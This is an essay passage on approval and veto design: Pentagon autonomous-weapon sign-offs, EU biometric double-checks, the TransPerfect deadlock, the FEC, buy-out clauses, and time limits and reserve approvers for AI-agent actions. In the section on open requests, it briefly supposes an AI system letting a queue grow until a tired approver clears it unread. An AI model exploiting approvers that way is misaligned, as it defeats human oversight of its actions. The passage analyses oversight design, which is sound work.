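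The accounting company could divide the work in a similar way. An automatic check, preferably built on a different model from the agents' own, would examine every routine action, while the five approvers would see perhaps a few plans a week. The company could also test the approvers by occasionally sending them a harmless imitation of a dangerous request. If the lawyer approves nine out of ten of these, the company should count the lawyer as about a tenth of an approver.

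## Rules that fix the number of signatures: US autonomous weapons and EU biometric identification

Claude Code's users can switch off its permission prompts, but some governments have binding rules that set how many people must approve a decision. A Pentagon directive requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons. The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm certain matches from face recognition and similar systems.

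### Which weapons need senior approval

The US procedure dates from 2012. The Department of Defense revised it in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A drone that searches an area for radar stations and attacks any it finds is autonomous, while a missile that homes in on a ship an operator has chosen is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

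Some autonomous weapons are also exempt. One example is a supervised gun on a crewed ship that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles, which is exempt because it defends people against very fast or massed attacks. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles from enemy equipment are exempt too, as are devices that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive does not cover cyberweapons or mines.

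Every other autonomous weapon needs three signatures before formal development and three more before fielding, which means putting it into operational use.

| Official | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | signs | signs |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | signs | signs |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | signs | – |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | – | signs |

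Before development, the officials verify that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commanders intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

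Before approving a weapon for fielding, officials look for results instead of plans. Tests must have covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and engineers must have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators need training and a clear way to switch functions off. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) links the requirement for understandable controls to operators' ability to make informed decisions about using the weapon.

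### Three signatures under one secretary

On paper, each of the three officials can block a weapon, but all of them serve under the secretary of defense. By the tests of independence that apply to OpenAI's boards, they probably count as fewer than three veto players. The policy chief has to consider allies and the law of war, while the vice chairman thinks about what commanders need, so they may disagree about a weapon when the secretary has no strong view of it. If the secretary has publicly demanded the weapon, requiring three signatures may be little more of a check than requiring one.

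The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the four officials in the table asks. An official whose colleague refuses to sign can therefore ask the deputy secretary for a waiver. The directive does not define urgency, set a time limit on waivers or require anyone to announce them.

Coleman's measures show how much the waiver could matter. Without it, a weapon goes through only if all three officials sign, which is one of eight possible combinations of signatures and refusals. Each signer can always prevent action, which is a power of 1 on Coleman's measure. Suppose instead that every case counts as urgent, and that the deputy secretary's agreement plus one willing signer is enough. (This leaves out the fourth official, who can ask for a waiver but does not sign at that stage.) Half of the sixteen combinations of choices by the three signers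 and the deputy secretary then lead to approval. Each signer's power to prevent action falls to 0.25, while the deputy secretary's is 0.75.

In practice the deputy secretary would presumably reject some claims of urgency, so the signers keep more power than this. But an official who withheld a signature to get a bigger testing budget could get no more than the others would concede to avoid seeking a waiver. The same limit applies to an official who refuses because the weapon is unsafe. A waiver covers only the senior review, so the directive's separate requirements for testing and for a legal review by the military service still apply.

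### Approval to start, with no renewal

The directive sets no expiry date for an approval and no procedure for a signer to withdraw one. Operators can switch a weapon off and commanders can decline to use it, but the three officials do not have to agree again for it to stay in service, and their approval stands even if they would refuse it today.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. This helps guard against gradual drift, because the comparison is with the approved version rather than last month's, and twenty small software updates can add up to a substantial change. The accounting company's million-dollar limit has no such provision.

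However, someone has to notice the change. The directive requires monitoring, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found gaps in how the Pentagon monitors its AI projects more generally. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

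The military services submit weapons for approval, and a working group of officials from across the department can advise them when they ask. The department must document any decision that a weapon is exempt from the review, but Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted more clarity about who is responsible for that decision. A service that wants to field a drone quickly has a reason to describe it as semi-autonomous to avoid the review.

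### A review that nobody could be seen to use

Very little is publicly known about how officials have used the review. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the 2012 version of the review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems.

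Perhaps the exemptions covered nearly everything the services wanted, or the reviews were secret. The review may also have discouraged proposals without any being refused. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders saw it as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. A veto can discourage proposals if nobody knows what its holders will accept, and it is then hard to tell whether it stopped dangerous weapons or useful ones.

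The 2023 revision was meant to clarify the process with a flow chart and the new working group. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told reporters that it "doesn't change the approval requirements" (Breaking Defense, January 2023). Experts interviewed the next month thought it had turned a vague review into one that people could complete (Breaking Defense, February 2023). If they were right, the revision made approval easier without reducing the number of signatures required.

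### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had complained about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, according to NPR. In terms of the earlier table of mistakes, he thinks blocking a good weapon is worse than approving a bad one, which is a reason to require fewer signatures.

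A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

A rewrite could weaken the review without changing the number of signers, by changing which weapons count as autonomous. It could also extend the review. CSIS argues for treating the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which might require officials to approve software that chooses targets for many separate weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for a more modest update.

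Because the review rests on a directive, the department can change it without asking Congress. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the existing review into law and require records of failures and near misses. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion. Legislation would make the signers harder to remove, but it would not make them more independent of the secretary. It also would not supply the evidence they need, and the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 proposed cutting its operational testing office by two thirds.

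### Two people and one face

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

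The two people can work for the same organization, and one of them can be the system's operator. According to the Act's preamble, it could be enough for the system to log the two checks automatically.

A large exception covers police, migration, border control and asylum work where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. In these areas, a mistaken match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Unlike the Pentagon's waiver, this exception has to come from a law, so a police chief cannot grant it in the middle of a case. But once a country passes such a law, the exception can cover every case of that kind.

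The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

### Checking a fact and judging a policy

Two examiners comparing a face with a photograph would agree if both had perfect information, because the question has a right answer. Three officials with perfect information about a weapon could still disagree, because they may differ over how much risk is worth taking. The directive doesn't specify how much is, defining the aim only as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

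Suppose three officials must agree on how many hours a drone may hunt for targets without new orders, and their ideal limits are 2, 5 and 10 hours. If there is no drone unless they all agree, the longest limit all three will approve is 4 hours. Adding a fourth official who prefers 1 hour would cut that to 2, even if nobody has made a mistake.

The second examiner is there to catch the first one's errors, since a face match leaves nothing to negotiate. Suppose a system flags 50 people, of whom 10 are on the watch list. Each examiner confirms 95 percent of the true matches and 20 percent of the false ones. One examiner would confirm 8 of the 40 people who are not on the list. Requiring two independent examiners to agree would cut that to fewer than 2, and they would still confirm 9 of the 10 true matches.

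The word "separately" in Article 14(5) is therefore essential. If the second examiner sees the first one's answer and copies it half the time, the pair will confirm nearly 5 innocent people as matches. The number could be higher if examiners are as inattentive as the testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code.

Article 14(5) also doesn't settle what happens when the two examiners disagree. If a police force could consult up to five examiners and needed only two to say yes, it would wrongly confirm more than 10 of the 40 innocent people, which is worse than relying on one examiner. A sensible force would respond to a disagreement by looking for other evidence, such as proof that the person was in another city.

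Examiners have less leverage than the officials. An examiner who refused to confirm a match in the hope of a pay rise would risk being caught, because a colleague can look at the same two pictures. It is much harder to show that an official's concern about a weapon is insincere.

The accounting company's million-dollar payments raise both a factual question and a policy question. Two trained employees could separately check whether the bank account belongs to the supplier, while the approvers decide whether the company should spend the money. If all five approvers sign one form that covers both questions, each may assume that somebody else has called the bank.

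### Anthropic's two limits on military use

A supplier can also hold something like a veto. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth required companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

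On 27 February Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over the military's operational decisions. The Pentagon said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, that the law already set the limits, and that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published the company's account the day before. He accepted that the government makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court.

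Anthropic's limits excluded two kinds of use in advance, so unlike an approver who reviews each request, the company could not demand something new before every mission. Hegseth's complaint still has some merit, because contract terms need interpreting. If a commander and Anthropic disagreed about whether a drone was fully autonomous, and the company could withdraw its model, its interpretation might prevail during an operation. Just Security notes that the directive's definitions had already come up in the dispute.

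A supplier's leverage depends on how quickly the customer can replace that supplier. The Pentagon could look for a company with fewer conditions, but replacing a model that military staff already rely on takes time. Trump's June memorandum addressed this dependence by barring companies from disabling models the military has deployed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. A supplier can still decline to sell a model, but once the military has deployed it, the supplier is in much the same position as the officials who sign for a weapon, whose consent the Pentagon needs to start using the weapon but not to continue.

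The accounting company may have a supplier like this that it hasn't listed as an approver. If its agents run on another firm's model, that firm could stop them by ending the service, whatever the five approvers want. A contract requiring a month's notice would reduce the threat, but the supplier would then need a separate right to suspend the model immediately if it found a dangerous fault.

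## Breaking a tie: TransPerfect and other evenly split companies

A deadlock is a standstill in which the approvers can neither agree nor be overruled. The three officials who sign off on an American autonomous weapon all work for the secretary of defense, who can settle a disagreement among them. The two founders of TransPerfect, a translation company in New York, had no superior who could do this. They blocked each other's decisions for years, until a Delaware court ordered the sale of their profitable company.

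### TransPerfect's two directors

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded TransPerfect in 1992, while living together in a business school dormitory. They became engaged in 1996 and Elting ended the engagement in 1997, but they kept running the company as co-chief executives. It grew to more than 3,500 full-time employees and 92 offices, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe v. Elting* (2017).

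Elting owned 50 of the 100 shares, Shawe owned 49, and his mother owned one. His mother's share let the company claim the benefits of being majority-owned by women, but Shawe treated the share as his own. The bylaws provided for three directors unless the shareholders chose another number, yet only the two founders served after 2007. A third director could have broken their ties, but neither founder had enough shares to elect one without the other's support.

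The trial court, Delaware's Court of Chancery, described "mutual hostaging" over acquisitions, hiring, bonuses, office locations and payments to shareholders. Elting refused to pay the lawyers defending the company in a patent case. Shawe refused to sign leases, interfered with the payroll and secretly read Elting's emails, including thousands she had exchanged with her lawyers. He wrote that he wanted to "create constant pain" for her until she agreed to his plans.

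Acquisitions had generally accounted for 16.5 to 20 percent of annual revenue, and the company made none after 2013. Its chief operating officer described a "mass exodus" from the accounting and finance departments. But the company still made money, so neither founder had to give way quickly.

### The legal test and the sale

The founders filed four lawsuits against each other in May 2014. In one of them, Elting asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian who would sell the company. Section 226 of Delaware's corporation law allows a custodian in either of two situations relevant here:

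- The shareholders are too divided to replace directors whose terms have expired.
- Divisions among the directors are causing or threatening irreparable injury to the business, and the shareholders cannot end those divisions.

The founders accepted that they could not elect new directors, which met the first test. The court found that the second test was also met, because even a profitable company can suffer irreparable injury.

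The court first appointed a custodian to mediate and delayed its decision for two months while the founders negotiated. When the talks failed, it considered three remedies. Doing nothing would have let the damage continue, and Shawe's behaviour made it unlikely that an outsider would pay Elting a fair price for her shares. A custodian with a tie-breaking vote might have had to keep voting for decades, because both founders were fairly young. On 13 August 2015 the court chose a sale, which it called an unusual remedy and a last resort.

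The sale took almost three more years. The court issued a detailed order in July 2016, as LexBlog's *Chancery Denies Application for Interlocutory Appeal in TransPerfect Global Inc. Case* (2017) recounts, and the Supreme Court upheld it in February 2017 with one judge dissenting. According to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global Inc* (2018), the Court of Chancery approved a modified auction over Shawe's objections in November 2017 and the resulting sale on 15 February 2018, and the Supreme Court affirmed that decision on 3 May.

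Shawe bought Elting's half for $385 million, which valued the company at $770 million. The dispute had by then been in court for four years. The trial court had held twelve hearings, decided sixteen motions and conducted a six-day trial before it ordered the sale. It also made Shawe pay about $7.1 million towards Elting's legal costs because of his misconduct during the case.

A law review note, also titled *Shawe v. Elting* (2018), argues that the courts interpreted irreparable harm too broadly. The breadth of that test affects bargaining in other companies. If a forced sale is easy to get, a partner who wants to leave can threaten to sue and even has a reason to make the quarrel worse, but if it is nearly impossible, an obstructive partner can trap the other in the company.

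### A commission built to split

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, has an even number of members on purpose. It has six commissioners, at most three from one party, and needs at least four votes to act, according to the FEC's *Leadership and structure*. Three commissioners from one party therefore cannot use the agency against the other. But a 3–3 vote means no enforcement, which favours the accused. Adav Noti, a former FEC general counsel, told Michigan Public (2025) that the commission often deadlocked and had accomplished little of value even with all six members.

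In 2025 the commission fell below the four members it needs to approve enforcement actions or issue advisory opinions, though staff still process routine filings (Greenwood, 2026, *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*). By 2 December 2026 only two commissioners remained, both Democrats. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a backlog of more than 300 cases. Nearly a third are close to the five-year limit for bringing them, and letting a case expire helps the accused as much as dismissing it would.

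A Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees on 1 December. If the Senate confirms them, the commission will have the four members it needs to act, but all four will have to agree. With six members, 22 of the 64 possible combinations of yes and no votes (34 percent) are enough to act. With four members, only one of 16 (6 percent) is enough. Each commissioner would have a veto, which nobody has when all six seats are full.

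An even split is a reasonable safeguard only when doing nothing is safe.

### Ways to end a deadlock

Equal partners can agree in advance on how to end a deadlock. The method affects their bargaining even if they never use it, because neither partner will accept a deal worse than what they expect to get by using it.

Suppose partners A and B must agree on an advertising budget. A wants to spend $2 million and B wants $8 million. The current budget is $4 million, and any change would make one of them worse off, so the budget stays at $4 million.

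A casting vote is an extra vote that one person, often the chair, can use to break a tie. If A has it, the budget falls to $2 million unless B offers A something in return for a larger budget. This method is quick and cheap, but A no longer needs B's consent. The partners could limit the imbalance by giving A the casting vote on spending and B the casting vote on products.

Escalation sends the dispute to someone more senior. Suppose both partners expect that person to choose $6 million, and each dislikes the time and embarrassment of escalating as much as having the budget move another $1 million from their ideal. To avoid escalating, A would accept any budget up to $7 million, and B would accept anything from $5 million, so they can settle between those figures themselves. If escalating took no time and caused no embarrassment, they might do it for every small disagreement.

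A mediator helps the partners talk but cannot decide for them, so mediation is of little use if one partner benefits from waiting. An expert with the power to decide can end the dispute, but the partners may try to manipulate the decision. If they expect the expert to split the difference, A has a reason to ask for a budget of zero and B for $12 million. The expert could instead be required to choose one of the two proposals unchanged. If both partners think the expert favours about $5 million, a $2 million proposal from A would lose to a $6 million proposal from B, so A has a reason to propose something closer to $5 million.

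If the partners take turns having the final say, A might decide this quarter and B the next. Each has some reason to be considerate, because the other will soon be in charge. But A could sign a five-year advertising contract during a single turn, and either partner could delay a request until their own turn. Rotation works best for frequent decisions that are easy to reverse.

The partners can also separate, either through a buy-out clause in their contract or through a court-ordered dissolution or sale. TransPerfect's founders went through a slow, court-ordered sale. A buy-out clause can be much faster, but its result depends on who names the price and who has cash.

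### Naming a price in a shoot-out

Under a shoot-out clause, one partner names a price for half of the company, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. It resembles the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other picks a piece.

Suppose A and B each own half of a company that A values at 100 and B values at 80. Half is worth 50 to A and 40 to B. If both know these values, A can name a price just above 40. B sells, and A owns a company worth 100 after paying about 40, for a net value of about 60. If B names the price instead, B can ask for just under 50, A buys, and each partner ends up with about 50. Either partner gains about 10 by naming the price, and A, who values the company more, ends up owning it in both cases.

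A partner who does not know the other's valuation may prefer to choose between buying and selling rather than name the price. A partner who must name the price, and who values the company at $v$, can guarantee a gain of $v/2$ by naming $v/2$ for a half share. If the other partner buys, the one who named the price receives $v/2$. If the other partner sells, the one who named the price pays $v/2$ and owns the whole company, worth $v$, which again leaves $v/2$.

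A's safe price is therefore 50. Suppose A takes a risk and names 40, but B secretly values the company at 90. B then buys, so A receives only 40 and the company goes to the partner who values it less. If B instead cautiously names 40, A buys and gains the full 60 without having to name a price.

Lack of cash can change the result. Suppose A can raise only 20. If B names a price just above 20, A has to sell, even if A would much rather buy.

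| Situation | Price of half | New owner | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A names the price, both have enough cash | 40 | A | 60 | 40 |
| B names the price, both have enough cash | 50 | A | 50 | 50 |
| B names the price, A can raise only 20 | 20 | B | 20 | 60 |
| A names the price, A can raise only 20 | 40 | B | 40 | 40 |

The shortage costs A up to 30. It also leaves the two of them with 20 less in total, because B ends up with a company that is worth more to A. B can also win other arguments by threatening to use the clause. Giving A several months to find a lender or an outside investor would weaken that threat, as would an auction open to outside bidders.

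Partners rarely trigger these clauses. Richard Brooks, Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier offered an explanation in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (2010). In their model, some owners know more than others about what the company is worth. An owner who knows it is worth a lot wants to buy cheaply without giving the other owner the option of buying at the same low price. Such owners prefer an ordinary offer, either to buy or to sell, and some negotiations then fail even though the company would do better with a single owner. Their laboratory experiments supported these predictions.

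### When an approver does not answer

Approvers of an AI system's actions cannot sensibly buy each other out. If the accounting company's head of finance could buy the lawyer's veto, the company would lose a safeguard. The company can still break a tie with a default outcome, a time limit, a reserve approver or an outside expert.

Several recent designs for software that controls AI agents set a time limit for approval, and most refuse the action by default if nobody answers in time. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) recommends this default for actions that need approval and requires it for actions that the system has deferred. *Right to History* (2026) makes the time limit optional but treats its expiry as a rejection. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, applies the same caution to technical failures. Fatmi's system refused or deferred the action in all 200 tests of time-outs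 and emergency shut-offs.

A request can also stay open. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an escalation in which the agent stays suspended until a higher authority responds.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that combines votes from several evaluators, most of them software. The system rejects or escalates a request when too few evaluators respond. The prototype requires three approvals for a low-risk change and four for a high-risk one, and it lets some evaluators veto changes to protected resources. The approvals must also come from different kinds of evaluator, such as one that checks policy and one that simulates the change's effects.

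Automatically refusing a request when time runs out settles the matter, but it lets every compulsory approver veto a request by not answering. The lawyer could block a product this way and never have to explain why. The company could discourage this by recording who failed to answer each request.

A short time limit also blocks actions that everyone supports. Suppose each of the five approvers takes two hours on average to answer, with the exponential response times used for Compound, and a request expires after four hours. All five answer before the deadline in only 48 percent of cases. At least four do so in 86 percent, so requiring any four answers instead of all five would let many more requests through.

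If requests stay open instead, an AI management could build up a long queue and wait for a tired approver to clear it unread. AARM limits how many deferred actions can accumulate in a session and refuses any more. In *Right to History*, an agent whose request is rejected loses a fifth of the resources reserved for the action. That discourages careless requests, but it also penalizes the agent when an approver is on leave.

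An approver's leverage depends on how much work stops until they approve. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that lets the agent do other tasks while one action waits for approval, so a lawyer who has not signed one contract cannot hold up all the company's invoices.

Circumstances can change while an action awaits approval. *Agent-First Tool API* saves the details of the action and resumes from the same point after approval, so the agent cannot change what the approver agreed to. *Right to History* and Fatmi's design check the action again before it runs. Both precautions are useful, because a payment should go to the supplier the approver saw, but not if the company suspended that supplier overnight.

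These defaults are safest when the request is for something new. If agents are charging customers twice and the request is to correct them, the default should be to suspend billing until the approvers respond, because an automatic refusal would let the double charges continue. He and Yu's design also allows different approval rules in an emergency, but still requires a record and a later review. In their prototype, permissions issued this way typically last two minutes.

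### A reserve approver

A reserve approver replaces someone who does not answer. If the accounting company requires five signatures within four hours and also sends each request to a sixth person, the chance of getting five answers in time rises from 48 to 81 percent. The reserve should not replace someone who refuses, because the AI management would then get a second chance whenever the lawyer said no.

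A reserve approver can also break a tie in an even-numbered group, but this affects how the group bargains. Suppose two of four approvers want to release a product and two want more tests. If everyone knows that the reserve favours release, the two who want to release have little reason to compromise. Drawing the reserve at random from a short list would make the result less predictable and give both pairs a reason to settle.

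The company should appoint the reserve tie-breaker before a dispute arises. TransPerfect's bylaws provided for a third director, but by the time the founders needed one, they could not agree on anybody. Similarly, the president and the Senate can leave the FEC unable to act by not filling its empty seats.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI panel

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to use outside experts for a decision with large financial stakes. Their partnership had long included special terms for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is hard to apply in a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that an earlier agreement had defined AGI as OpenAI systems that could generate about $100 billion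 in profits.

Under the October agreement, an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 regardless of the verdict.

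The panel could reject a declaration of AGI but could not make one. OpenAI could therefore choose when to ask for the panel's approval, while Microsoft had some protection against a declaration made to end the payments. Both companies had a strong interest in who sat on the panel and how it interpreted the definition of AGI. A panel that expected AGI to run a whole company might disagree with one that was satisfied by high scores on professional exams.

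The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and process had not changed. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that the revenue payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement did not mention the panel. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Willison's history of the clause includes no ruling by the panel.

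Less than five months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived. If OpenAI had formally declared this under the October agreement, the panel would have had to decide a question worth a lot of money to both companies. With a date and a cap, neither company has to persuade anyone that a model is or isn't AGI.

The accounting company could likewise save outside experts for narrow questions. It is much easier for an expert to check whether the agents have stopped double-charging customers than whether they are "safe". If the approvers know that the expert will examine a sample of invoices, they also have a reason to examine the invoices themselves before arguing. For broader questions, such as how much freedom the agents should have next year, the approvers could agree on a fixed limit and a date to reconsider it.
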